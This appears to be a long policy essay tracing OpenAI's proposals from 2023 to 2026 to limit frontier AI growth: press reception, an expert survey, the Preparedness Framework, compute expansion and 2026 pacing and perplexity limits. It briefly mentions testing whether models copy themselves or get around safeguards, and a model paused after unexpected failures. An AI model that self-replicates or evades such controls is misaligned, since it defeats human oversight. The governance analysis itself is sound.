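A limit of 8 points a year would be easier to police. The frontier has recently gained about 15 points a year from roughly five times more compute and six times better methods, which together make a factor of 30. If equal multiplications bring equal numbers of points, 8 points need a factor of

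30^(8/15) ≈ 6

and better methods alone would provide that. The compute needed to reach the ceiling would stay about the same, so the number of possible runs would grow only as fast as the world's computing capacity. After three years it would have risen about 36 times, against 8,000 times under a freeze. The assumptions are crude, and a freeze might also discourage people from looking for better methods. Still, a limit that lets the frontier rise leaves far fewer people in a position to break it.

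A yearly limit also leaves developers less to gain from cheating than a freeze would, though the temptation grows each year. If developers could advance by 15 points a year and the agreement allowed 8, one that cheated could be 21 points ahead after three years, nearly the distance from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5. Under a freeze, it could be 45 points ahead.

An enforced limit would nevertheless have to be global. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres, partly because few companies make them. But a developer can spread a training run over several sites, so inspectors may have to watch fairly small sites, with perhaps 5,000 chips. One of the more promising safeguards they describe would connect chips in groups of, say, 128, and give each group only a slow link to the outside. The link would be fast enough to serve customers, but too slow for many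 groups to train a model together. Scher and Thiergart think governments could probably verify many kinds of agreement, even at short notice, if they had the political will, but most of the methods in their report still need years of research.

This would be surveillance of hardware, which is much less intrusive than watching what everybody does on a computer. It is also close to the tracking of compute and energy use that Altman and colleagues proposed. If that is enough to enforce a growth limit, it could enforce a halt too, at least while building the most capable models takes a very large number of chips. Their argument works better against a permanent ban than against a temporary halt, and the pause letter had asked only for a halt of at least six months.

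A growth limit on capability would need closer supervision than a halt in one respect. During a halt, any large training run an inspector found would be a violation. Under a growth limit, the same run might be legal, and the inspector would have to test the model to find out. A company could also hide a finished model, because it takes up little space and no longer needs the chips that trained it. Scher and Thiergart have some confidence in an older way of detecting this, which is to protect whistleblowers and interview staff.

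## May to December 2023: how the second post was received

Most journalists who covered *Governance of superintelligence* wrote about the proposed international agency, and several did not mention the yearly limit on capability growth. Online, readers mostly argued about the post's tone, the feasibility of its proposals and OpenAI's motives.

### The agency in the headlines

The Washington Examiner's headline on the evening of 22 May, *ChatGPT developer calls for international regulatory agency for powerful AI* (2023), was typical of the coverage. Moon (2023), in *How three tech insiders view AI regulation*, began the next morning's Semafor report with the call for an international authority and left out the growth limit. Quartz also left it out, and questioned the IAEA as a model. North Korea joined the IAEA in 1974, later expelled its inspectors and left in 1994, and budget cuts have since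 made it harder for the agency to keep up with inspections. Stewart (2023), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in June, also thought nuclear governance a poor model for regulating AGI. Specialists may have passed over the growth limit partly because, unlike the proposed agency, it had no precedent they could criticise.

Some reports gave a mistaken idea of the post. Cuthbertson (2023), in *ChatGPT creator says AI ‘superintelligence’ is impossible to stop*, reported in the *Independent* that OpenAI had warned lawmakers against trying to stop superintelligence, but omitted its founders' suggestion of slowing it down. Prakash (2023), in *OpenAI’s Sam Altman and Google’s Sundar Pichai are now begging governments*, correctly described the joint government project as one way to coordinate developers, but gave the IAEA-style agency as the alternative. In the post, the alternative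 is the growth limit, and the agency is a separate proposal that would back up the limit.

TechCrunch quoted the founders' sentence on the need for coordination but ended the quotation just before the growth limit. It described the post as light on details and commitments, and summed up the proposal as "maybe we should, like, do something". It also reported that OpenAI's leaders supported "tapping the brakes" but had no plans to do so yet. That is a fair account of their attitude, but it leaves out the specific limit they had suggested.

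Other outlets did mention the limit, usually in a single clause. Starkville Daily News' *AI will eventually need an international authority, OpenAI leaders say* referred to "curbs on annual growth rates". The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* and DailyAI's *OpenAI CEO frames regulation for superintelligent AIs* (2023) both correctly listed it as one of two ways to coordinate developers. The DailyAI article added that there was little sign so far of AI leaders working together.

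Inquirer's *AI Regulations Proposed By OpenAI Leaders* suggested that, under an annual limit, countries could require companies to work only on specific features in a given year. Nothing in the post supports this, but Altman and his co-authors had given no unit, rate or example, so anyone explaining to the public what the limit would mean in practice had to make something up.

The same week's coverage included two other ideas about the speed of AI development. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who had just left Google, told reporters that companies should not scale up their systems further until they understood whether they could control them. This halt would apply regardless of how fast companies had been growing. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, wanted the main companies to agree among themselves not to start a "race to the bottom", because he thought government rules would be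 too restrictive. According to Moon, he thought the difficulty was getting the industry to agree on which guardrails to adopt. Altman and colleagues also wanted an agreement, but one backed by a new organisation.

### Arguments on the forums

The user who shared the post on the Effective Altruism Forum listed the passages that stood out, including the sentence on coordination but not the growth limit that follows it. The thread drew only a handful of comments, most of them about how the founders had described superintelligence.

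One reader found the post emotionally hard to read and objected to its prediction that AI might do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. The reader considered this a euphemism and thought the founders really expected something more like thousands of years of scientific and economic progress in a short time. An OpenAI employee who had given feedback on the post replied that they did not love the comparison either, but that it was one of many ways to convey the stakes and was not meant to hide anything. The employee wrote that a computer as capable as a large corporation already sounds crazy to most people, and that comparing your own product to nuclear weapons does not play it down. The reader was not persuaded, and added that Altman's recent Senate testimony had avoided the subject of extreme risk in a way that felt dishonest. The employee accepted that outsiders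 had reason to be sceptical of the motives of people in the industry.

The dispute was partly about wording, but it does affect the case for a growth limit. A worldwide limit would be an extreme response to an AI that does the work of one big company. It makes much more sense if the danger is a burst of progress too sudden for anyone to react to. The founders therefore proposed a strong measure while describing the danger in fairly mild terms. A commenter with experience of corporate research defended the comparison and came close to supplying the missing argument. The commenter argued that once an AI can do a researcher's job, a company can copy it a hundred times and have a hundred researchers who work day and night and never forget anything.

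On LessWrong, where the same summary appeared, readers disagreed about whether anyone could hold AI back. In the thread *"Governance of superintelligence" by OpenAI*, one commenter wrote that there were decent suggestions for making AI systems safe, but no equally promising ones for persuading almost everybody to pass up the opportunities that more capable systems offer. This objection applies to a growth limit as well as to a halt, since both fail if an important developer refuses to take part, but it is slightly weaker against a limit, which asks developers to give up less.

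Hardly anyone on these forums treated the growth limit as the main point of the post. One exception was the commenter Soroush Pour, who thought another user had judged the post unfairly. He quoted the sentence proposing the limit in full to show that OpenAI had specifically called for slower AI progress. Pour was right that others had missed the sentence, but he read too much into it. The founders offered the limit as one of two possibilities, and their wording also allowed an agreement to keep growing at the existing rate. In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023), even a writer who was on balance a fan of OpenAI could not tell from the post whether they would agree with the company's approach to superintelligence, and expected to find out over the next year or two.

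### A slowdown from a company that had rejected a pause

The fullest discussion of the growth limit was in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. *Superintelligence* (2023) predicted that any plan requiring collective coordination would fail, because not everyone believes superintelligence is a threat or even possible. It still called the limit "interesting", as long as smaller efforts such as open-source projects were left alone, as the founders seemed to intend. Quartz, however, noted that the post did not make clear which models the exemption covered.

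The newsletter's writer also doubted that OpenAI believed in its proposal. The company had rejected a six-month pause only weeks earlier, and in an April talk Greg Brockman had defended gradual releases with the overhang argument. The writer accepted this argument and asked why it was not also an argument against the growth limit.

A growth limit has the same problem as a pause to some extent, because training runs could jump in size when the limit ended. But a limit can be lifted gradually, while a pause with a fixed end date ends all at once. Companies would also keep releasing slightly stronger models throughout, which is what Brockman wanted. So OpenAI could consistently oppose a pause and support a growth limit, but the founders did not explain this in May.

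The writer was just as sceptical of the founders' claim that stopping would be risky and difficult. The founders argued that superintelligence was "inherently part of the technological path we are on", which the writer treated as a prophecy they could fulfil themselves. Within three months, Altman had gone from discussing superintelligence as a long-term matter to calling for its governance, and the writer doubted that the technology had changed enough to explain the shift.

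### Rules for later, and rules for now

Some critics thought OpenAI gained from talking about regulating future systems. The Algorithmic Bridge suggested that existing regulators could deal with current problems, so the possibility of superintelligence might be the only reason to create a new agency, which OpenAI could then influence. Critics were similarly suspicious of the one-sentence warning about extinction that Altman signed a week after the post. The writer Alex Kantrowitz speculated that the publicity might be connected to AI executives' calls for more regulation. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) compared those calls to the approach social media companies such as Facebook had once taken. Meyer thought the warning exaggerated the technology's power and drew attention away from propaganda and bias.

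Events in Europe made the charge more concrete. The European Union was drafting its AI Act, a law that sets stricter duties for riskier uses of AI. *Rising Calls for Regulation*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Altman expressed support for new laws, including this one, during his world tour at the time. But on 24 May, two days after the post, he told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the Act and would stop operating in the EU if it could not. After an outcry, he wrote on Twitter that the company had no plans to leave.

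In June, TIME magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 to weaken parts of the Act. The company had argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, even though customers might use it in high-risk ways. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views, that the draft had changed considerably since then, and that it supported the EU's aim of making AI safe.

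The lobbying does not show that the May post was insincere. OpenAI had asked for lighter duties on existing models months before the 2023 posts, and in May its founders openly wrote that those models carried risks comparable to other internet technologies. Altman had also called for regulating superhuman AI in 2015, before OpenAI existed, and the Algorithmic Bridge writer judged him sincere partly for that reason. The better criticism is that OpenAI's position placed little burden on it at the time. European officials were writing rules that could have raised its costs within a few years, while the growth limit had no date and depended on an organisation that did not exist.

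### Would an agreement protect the leading companies?

A related worry was that regulation would strengthen the few companies already in front. In the same month Lina Khan, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the American competition regulator, wrote that a handful of powerful businesses controlled the raw materials that start-ups need to build AI. But she warned that too little regulation would leave those businesses in control. The directors of a Stanford University institute had also reported that a small set of private companies increasingly determined the course of AI.

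Critics argued that licences and a new agency would entrench the leading companies, but they seldom if ever said this of the growth limit. Licences and audits are the more natural target for this argument because they cost a small company about as much as a large one. A growth limit would protect the leaders only if each company's allowance depended on its own earlier models. The wording of the May post suggests a shared ceiling, but the leading developers would presumably have helped to write the rules and would have had good reason to prefer separate allowances.

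### What experts thought of gradual scaling

The best evidence of what specialists thought of such measures in 2023 is a survey that finished two weeks before the May post, reported in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023). The researchers invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society to judge 50 statements about what companies trying to build AGI should do. Between 26 April and 8 May, 51 replied, about half of whom worked at such companies. The survey did not mention OpenAI's proposals, but some of its statements were similar to them.

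| What the companies should do | Agreed | Strongly agreed | Disagreed | Number asked who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission third-party audits before deploying powerful models | 98.0% | 84.3% | 2.0% | 51 |
| Assess risks before training powerful models | 94.1% | 78.4% | 5.9% | 51 |
| Increase compute for their largest training runs only gradually | 80.4% | 39.2% | 3.9% | 51 |
| Register training runs above a certain size with a state actor | 78.4% | 37.3% | 9.8% | 51 |
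| Not deploy models much more capable than any existing ones | 56.8% | 21.6% | 16.2% | 37 |

The experts favoured gradual growth in compute, though less strongly than outside checks. Only two of the 51 disagreed with it, but fewer than half strongly agreed. It ranked 41st of the 50 statements by average score, more because the others were popular than because experts opposed it.

The statement in the last row is the closest to the May proposal, and it drew more disagreement than any other in the survey. So the experts were noticeably less keen on avoiding jumps in capability than on avoiding jumps in compute, while OpenAI's founders moved from limiting compute to limiting capability. The comparison is imperfect because the statement was optional, so fewer people answered it, and because it concerned which models a company releases, whereas the founders wanted to limit the growth of the frontier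 itself. Schuett and colleagues did not ask people for their reasons.

Schuett and colleagues suspected that the abstract wording of the statements also raised the scores. They had not said when companies should adopt each practice, so one respondent might have been thinking of the next year and another of the period just before AGI. A company that made its training runs five times larger every year could also have called that gradual. Each statement described what a company should do by itself, so someone could support gradual scaling and still oppose an agreement to enforce it. The researchers chose the experts partly from people they already knew, and most specialised in AGI safety or governance, so the survey doesn't show what AI researchers in general thought.

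Respondents could also suggest practices that were missing from the list. One proposed that companies consider caps on the size of models, and another idea was to build systems from several models of limited size instead of one that keeps growing. A third was for companies to tell each other how large their computing clusters were and what they planned to train, so that nobody would misjudge how far ahead a rival was. This would also have provided some of the information needed for a growth limit. At a workshop that Schuett and colleagues held on 5 May, participants named obstacles to an agreement. Companies might accept lower profits only if their rivals did too, they feared that a less responsible developer would get ahead of them, and cooperation might break antitrust law.

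### A number for the limit

At least one person did propose a figure in 2023, but for compute. A LessWrong post that spring suggested that training compute should grow by no more than 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, which is 58% a year (10^0.2 ≈ 1.58) or one doubling every 18 months. This is stricter than any of the rates considered earlier. If the ceiling had started at GPT-4's training compute, a run the size of Grok 4 would not have been allowed until about March 2030.

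The writer based the proposal on how fast society can adapt. The writer argued that an economy needs five to ten years to absorb a shock on the scale of ChatGPT, because companies replace workers slowly and a better chatbot does little to speed that up. OpenAI could therefore, in the writer's view, have released GPT-4 between 2028 and 2033 with the same social and economic benefits. That goes too far, since people who used GPT-4 for their own work or study did not have to wait for companies to reorganise. But the writer at least had a reason for choosing one rate over another. The founders could have used the same reasoning, since they also wanted coordination partly to help society absorb new systems.

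The writer estimated that GPT-4 took 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Under this limit, OpenAI would have released it in March 2029, six years later than it did. That date implies a ceiling of about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in March 2023, a sixteenth of what GPT-4 used. The actual delay would probably have been much shorter. If better methods made training three times as efficient each year, effective compute would have grown about 4.8-fold a year under the limit, and a compliant developer could have matched GPT-4 by around the end of 2024.

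For the growth of capability, the quantity in the May post, no figure seems to have attracted attention in 2023.

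## 2023 to 2025: what OpenAI did about outside review and growth

OpenAI mainly acted on the measures it could take without its competitors. By the end of 2025, outsiders had tested some of its models before release, and the company had published rules for when it would hold a model back. It had not promised to seek anyone's approval before a training run, and the leading developers had announced no agreement to limit growth. Meanwhile, OpenAI was planning to greatly expand its computing power.

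### Audits before release

Altman had promised to say more about independent audits later in 2023. In July OpenAI and six other companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta and Microsoft) made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, which OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reproduces. The one closest to an audit concerns red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. The companies would have independent experts, as well as their own staff, test every major public release of a model within scope. Testers would check, for instance, whether the model could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or copy itself. The companies would also publish a report on each of these models.

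This was testing rather than auditing as Brundage and colleagues had defined it, since a red team looks for faults in the model, not in the developer's conduct. The commitments also covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, so GPT-4 was exempt. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, pointed out that the companies had not said how the results would affect a decision to release. Senior managers did not have to see the results before release, and outside experts might test an early version that changed later in training. A company could report an alarming finding, release the model anyway and still meet the commitments.

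In October, OpenAI wrote a paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit, which AGORA summarises in *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk*. The paper described the company's progress on its July commitments and a framework it was developing. OpenAI published the framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), on 18 December, two weeks before the deadline Altman had promised to meet.

Under the framework, OpenAI would rate each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the model's ability to act on its own. It would rate the model with and without safeguards. Qualified, independent third parties would audit the ratings by repeating the tests or by checking whether the methods were sound.

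OpenAI kept control of when outside audits would happen. An internal body, the Safety Advisory Group, would set how often auditors came, and the company's leadership or board could ask for an audit at other times. There was no minimum frequency, so OpenAI could commission an audit for every model or hardly ever. In two worked examples in the framework, an audit takes place only "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found", which recalls the warning Brundage and colleagues gave in 2020. In a discussion of the *OpenAI Preparedness Framework* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter wanted a stronger commitment to outside evaluation and found only the sentence on audits relevant.

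In April 2025 OpenAI weakened that sentence. Under the revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025), outsiders evaluate a model's dangerous capabilities only if OpenAI decides that the release warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". The Safety Advisory Group may, but need not, ask independent experts for an opinion. The revision also usefully allowed outsiders to test the safeguards, on similar conditions, and extended the framework to significant AI agents that OpenAI used only internally. The extension partly closes a gap in the May 2023 proposal, which left unclear whether an inspecting authority could restrict a model that a company kept to itself.

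Outsiders tested OpenAI's models under these arrangements. For example, the American and British AI safety institutes jointly examined the reasoning model o1 before its release in December 2024 and published their findings. They could tell OpenAI about problems but had no power to block the release.

Assessments of how well OpenAI kept the July commitments depend on what they count. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about their behaviour. OpenAI came first with 83%, against an average of 52%. A high score means that a company did and disclosed what it had promised, but does not show that its tests were thorough. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* called adherence patchy after one year. It cited Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who follows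 the labs' safety work, and noted that OpenAI's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting faults, excluded problems with the models themselves.

### Review before training

The White House commitments and both versions of the Preparedness Framework do not require an outside body to approve a training run before it starts, and they do not mention any case in which one did.

An invented example in the 2023 framework comes closest to what Altman had suggested in February. In it, OpenAI's staff discover a better way of prompting models and calculate that a model still in training will reach the critical level of cybersecurity risk within six months. The Safety Advisory Group and the chief executive accept the forecast, and OpenAI stops training the model until it has safeguards that bring the risk down to high. A third-party audit confirms this before the company continues towards the critical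 level. But the audit would come after the training run had begun, OpenAI would choose the auditor, and its leadership would decide what to do next, subject to the board.

The 2023 framework also required OpenAI to test its models before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubled. The doubling rule was unusual because it tied testing to growth. If effective compute grew 15-fold a year, as the more cautious estimate of how fast methods improve implied, it would double about every three months, and OpenAI would have to test its strongest models roughly four times a year. A hundredfold increase in one run would have required six rounds of tests along the way. The rule did not limit growth itself, since a company with enough testers could scale up as quickly as it liked.

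In the 2025 version, OpenAI dropped the fixed trigger from its rules on what to test. If its forecasts suggested that a model might pose a severe risk while still in development, it would choose a suitable point in training to apply the framework. This approach is more flexible, but an outsider would find it harder to tell whether the company had complied.

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that moved toward giving governments the insight into large training runs that Altman had asked for. It required American companies to tell the federal government about any training run above 10²⁶ operations, including runs they had only planned. The threshold was about five times the estimated compute of GPT-4. The order did not give officials the power to refuse a run. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025.

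### Limits by level, with one exception for speed

Limiting growth required an agreement, and two developments in July 2023 might have led to one. In the White House commitments, companies promised to share information with each other and with governments, including information on advances in frontier capabilities. Five days later, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety standards and best practices. Ee and O'Brien thought the White House's endorsement might ease worries that cooperating on safety would break antitrust law.

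The companies did not publicly propose a limit through either the commitments or the Forum. None of the eight commitments mentions the growth of compute or capability. The Forum's founders wanted to develop standard evaluations and identify good practice. Three of the seven companies that had made the commitments were not founders, and neither was xAI, which later carried out the largest known training run. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) reported on the voluntary commitments it had made at the international AI summits in Bletchley and Seoul, and began its account of frontier risk with its own Preparedness Framework.

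The framework ties OpenAI's duties to how capable a model is, regardless of how quickly it got there. It sets a conditional ceiling, a level that a developer may not pass until it has met a safety condition.

The 2025 version has one exception, in the area of AI self-improvement, where a model can reach the critical level by speeding up progress. It does so if it brings about a "generational" improvement, such as the step from o1 to its successor o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 (four weeks, for example), and if this pace can continue for several months. OpenAI would then have to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

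This is the closest OpenAI came in these years to a rule about the speed of progress in capability, which was the subject of the May 2023 proposal, but it is very loose. If four weeks is a fifth of the 2024 figure, a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024, which is 2.6 generations a year. The halt would apply at about 13 generations a year, so OpenAI could advance four times as fast as in 2024, with a new generation every five weeks, without meeting this test. If "several months" means three, about three generations would pass before anybody could say the test had been met. A second test might apply sooner, because a model also counts as critical if it is a superhuman research scientist. Both tests concern progress that AI itself causes, and neither binds other developers.

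The 2025 framework also allowed OpenAI to lower its required safeguards if another developer released a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm the release, judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes this as a response to "shifts in the frontier landscape". Fortune (2025) reported that the revised framework divided AI safety experts, several of whom praised the company for publishing it voluntarily.

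The conditions are sensible as far as they go. But if two developers both had such a clause, each could keep citing the other's release as a reason to lower its own safeguards, while judging itself slightly stricter each time. OpenAI wrote that it wanted to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". An agreement binding all the leading developers would address that danger more directly, which was the strongest argument for the coordination Altman and his co-founders had called for in 2023.

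### The chip plans and the overhang argument

In early 2024 Altman was trying to increase the world's supply of AI chips. The Wall Street Journal reported in February that he was talking to investors, including the United Arab Emirates, about raising up to $7 trillion. According to GZERO Media's *Sam Altman’s chip ambitions*, the venture was code-named Tigris and would add another major company to chipmaking, an industry that depends heavily on Taiwan's TSMC and Korea's Samsung.

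The $7 trillion was never a firm plan, and the journalist Garrison Lovely predicted that Altman would not raise it. In Obsolete's *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, he calculated that even one percent of that sum would nearly double the previous year's spending on chipmaking equipment. He mainly argued that the proposal contradicted the overhang argument Altman had made a year earlier for reaching AGI soon.

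Lovely assumed that improving the first human-level AI would take additional compute, so the supply of chips would limit the speed of takeoff. More chip factories would allow a faster takeoff and, by making compute cheaper, also bring AGI sooner. Altman had wanted AGI to arrive soon and takeoff to be slow, and a large increase in chip production helps with the first goal but works against the second.

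A harsher critic, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy*, thought the move invalidated "the entire justification for OpenAI's strategy" and objected to putting such factories in the Emirates. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023, had reviewed drafts of the February post. Lovely didn't think any single thing had led the board to fire him, but he would have been surprised if the chip plans had not added to the tension.

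One reply to Lovely is that an overhang requires unused computing power, and in 2024 developers were using all they could get. If every new chip is used immediately, developers scale up in small steps and can find problems as they go. This is a fair defence of steady growth, but it doesn't justify hurrying, because a company can take chips away from its customers as soon as it has something more valuable to run on them. The computing power available for that depends on how many suitable chips exist, whether or not they were already in use.

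OpenAI kept expanding. On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump revoked the reporting rule, OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank, the software company Oracle and the Emirati fund MGX announced Stargate, a new company that intended to invest $500 billion over four years in data centres for OpenAI in the United States. That is an average of $125 billion a year, or 25 times Denain and Wu's estimate of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. The comparison exaggerates the increase, since data centres last for years and also serve customers, but the plan plainly did not call for slower growth.

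It also made a growth limit more expensive to accept, because a developer committed to years of construction might have to leave new capacity idle or find other work for it. If the limit applied only to compute for new models, OpenAI could have used the extra chips to serve customers, so the loss need not have been large as long as demand kept growing.

### OpenAI's case for more compute

OpenAI had reasons for wanting compute that do not depend on the overhang argument. In September 2026 its chief scientist wrote on its website that the company had concluded around 2017 that greater computing power was what drove progress. It therefore sought much more than it had planned, believing this was the only way to be at the frontier and influence the effects of AGI. OpenAI had said much the same in its Charter.

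The other reason is access. Altman wrote in February 2023 that more use of AI would generally do good and that he wanted to promote it, partly because wide access spreads power. A company needs chips to serve millions of people as well as to train models. This is a good argument for building data centres, but it has little bearing on how fast training runs should grow, since a developer could use most of its new chips to serve existing models.

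OpenAI could also fairly answer that it had broken no promise. Altman had written that a limit might be important "at some point", and he and his co-authors had excluded the systems of 2023 from their proposal. In April 2025 OpenAI stated that it had no models at the critical level. By its own standards, the time for a limit had not come. But nobody else could test this defence, because OpenAI had never said what would show that the time had come. The defence also does not account for the time needed to negotiate an agreement. A company that expected to need one would have had reason to begin talks well before a limit was needed.

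### "AI progress and recommendations", November 2025

OpenAI returned to the subject on 6 November 2025 in *AI progress and recommendations*, a short, unsigned post. OpenAI wrote that the risks of superintelligent systems were potentially catastrophic. It also wrote that empirical safety research could inform global decisions, such as "whether the whole field should slow development to more carefully study these systems" as developers got closer to AI capable of recursive self-improvement (repeatedly improving itself).

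| | February 2023 | May 2023 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would slow | growth in compute for new models | growth in capability at the frontier | "development" |
| Who would slow | the most advanced developers | the leading developers | "the whole field" |
| When | "at some point" | no date | near recursive self-improvement |
| Status of the idea | "may be important" | one of two ways to coordinate | a question for research to help answer |
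| Outside oversight | audits, and insight for governments | an international authority with powers to inspect | coordination with agencies of several countries |

The 2025 wording is clearer than the 2023 wording about when to consider slowing down. Recursive self-improvement is recognisable, though hard to date exactly, and OpenAI's framework already contained a test for it. The 2025 wording is vaguer about everything else, and OpenAI did not mention compute, a yearly rate or an agreement to slow. In 2023 Altman had at least suggested that a limit might be needed, but in 2025 OpenAI left the question of whether to slow down at all to later research. It did not include slowing down among the five things it said could help.

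The list included an agreement among developers, but not explicitly one to limit growth. OpenAI wrote that the frontier labs "should agree on shared safety principles" and should share safety research, what they learned about new risks, and "mechanisms to reduce race dynamics". A growth limit would be one such mechanism, so on a generous reading the list included the 2023 idea. The only example OpenAI gave was a common standard for AI control evaluations, which test whether a developer's safeguards would hold even if a model tried to get around them. It compared such standards to building codes and fire standards, which governments usually enforce, but did not say who would enforce the labs' agreement.

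OpenAI distinguished two views of AI that lead to different approaches to regulation. In the first, AI is a "normal technology" like the printing press or the internet, so society will have time to adapt and ordinary policy will work. In the second, superintelligence arrives at unprecedented speed, ordinary regulation will not do much, and companies will probably have to work closely with the executive branch and related agencies in several countries, such as the AI safety institutes. These institutes had tested models by agreement with the companies, so this approach differed greatly from the international authority proposed in May 2023.

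OpenAI wanted almost all uses of AI at "around today's capability levels" to face minimal new regulation, and it objected to separate rules in each of the 50 US states. Altman and colleagues had also exempted "today's systems" in May 2023, when the phrase meant GPT-4. By November 2025 it covered GPT-5, which scored about 24 points higher on Epoch AI's index, a gain equal to roughly three years' growth at the 2023 pace. If a regulator renewed such an exemption each year, it would cover more capable systems each time, and regulation would never reach the systems that OpenAI was worried about in its 2023 posts.

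OpenAI thought those systems were fairly close. It wrote that AI seemed "more like 80% of the way to an AI researcher than 20%", and it expected AI soon to do tasks that take a person days or weeks. It was pretty confident that AI would make more significant discoveries from 2028. A working AI researcher is most of what recursive self-improvement requires, so if OpenAI was right, the decision about slowing down might be only a few years away. OpenAI did not propose who should make that decision or how to measure how close the field had come. Its one firm rule was that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them, which would still allow a developer to build one before it could do so.

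## 2026: OpenAI proposes agreed limits again

In November 2025 OpenAI left the question of whether the whole field should slow down to future research. In 2026 the company concluded that it should. Around the middle of the year Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called in a joint post for an international body that could slow frontier development. Their proposal goes a little further than the authority proposed in May 2023, which had no clear power over training.

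### July: "at some point in the future"

In late July more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The blogger thezvi reprinted it with the companies' replies in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, saying that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. By the evening of 28 July about 350 OpenAI employees had signed, roughly 3% of the company's staff, including Pachocki and the chief research officer, Mark Chen.

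OpenAI endorsed the letter, writing that "at some point in the future" the acceleration of frontier development "may be so high that the world will need to pace" AI progress. Altman's sentence of February 2023 also used "at some point" and "may". OpenAI now tied the need for pacing to how fast development was accelerating, but it gave no figure for "so high". It also assigned preparation to an effort led by the US government, whereas in 2023 the developers were to agree among themselves.

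Nate Soares, who had criticised the draft of the February 2023 post, was slightly less critical of the letter. He called it decent "by the standards of 2024" and liked its admission that society might have to buy time, but objected to the words "may need". Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the letter, expected antitrust law to be an obstacle to a coordinated slowdown, as Brundage and colleagues had identified in 2020.

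### September: when development should "slow or stop"

OpenAI soon dropped the words "at some point". In early September, around the release of GPT-6 Astra, Pachocki told reporters that the company had been talking to outside organisations about "potential concrete standards" (Axios, *AI models are becoming unknowable*, 2026). In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote on 6 September that no lab had solved alignment (getting an AI to try to do the right thing by human standards) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety bars, and suggested outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce those bars.

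The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* found this odd coming from the head of research at the company that was releasing models fastest. Pachocki explained that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier, although he doubts that greatly speeding up research is the right choice for researchers collectively. This is a much clearer case for an agreement than either of the 2023 posts contained. He thought the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly was that people will need them to defend computer systems, and later much else, against other AIs. Any growth limit would hold back the defenders too, and he answered only that the need for defence must not excuse recklessness.

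Three days later Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, turned the essay into a policy programme in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He called for shared standards on when development should "slow or stop". He asked Congress for mandatory rules on the handful of laboratories at the frontier and wanted to exempt start-ups and small developers, much as the founders had in May 2023. He said OpenAI would work with other labs on voluntary standards until governments acted. He also put safety ahead of capability growth, two goals that Altman had weighed against each other in 2023, saying that developers should slow down if they cannot otherwise meet a safety bar.

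### OpenAI's own pauses

By then OpenAI had already held back some of its work without an agreement. It reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), dated 20 July, that it had paused internal access to a model trained for long tasks. The model had failed in new ways that tests before deployment had missed, and OpenAI used those failures to write new tests. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to do safety and security work, at what it called a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

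These pauses are evidence against the most cynical readings of OpenAI's 2023 proposals. Scott Alexander had doubted that companies racing in 2023 would behave responsibly once the stakes were higher, but OpenAI did stop valuable work when something had gone wrong. It stopped to make repairs, though, and decided by itself when they were good enough. It also complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival labs followed comparable standards.

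A pause in training also leaves the chips free for other work. A developer that used them all for experiments might resume training with better methods and recover much of the lost time.

### A limit on perplexity

On 22 November, Pachocki proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Developers would commit not to cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached "a certain concrete milestone". Altman called the essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while.

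Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pre-training, a model repeatedly guesses the next token and learns from its mistakes. To test it, developers use text they have kept out of training, and record the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next. For N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

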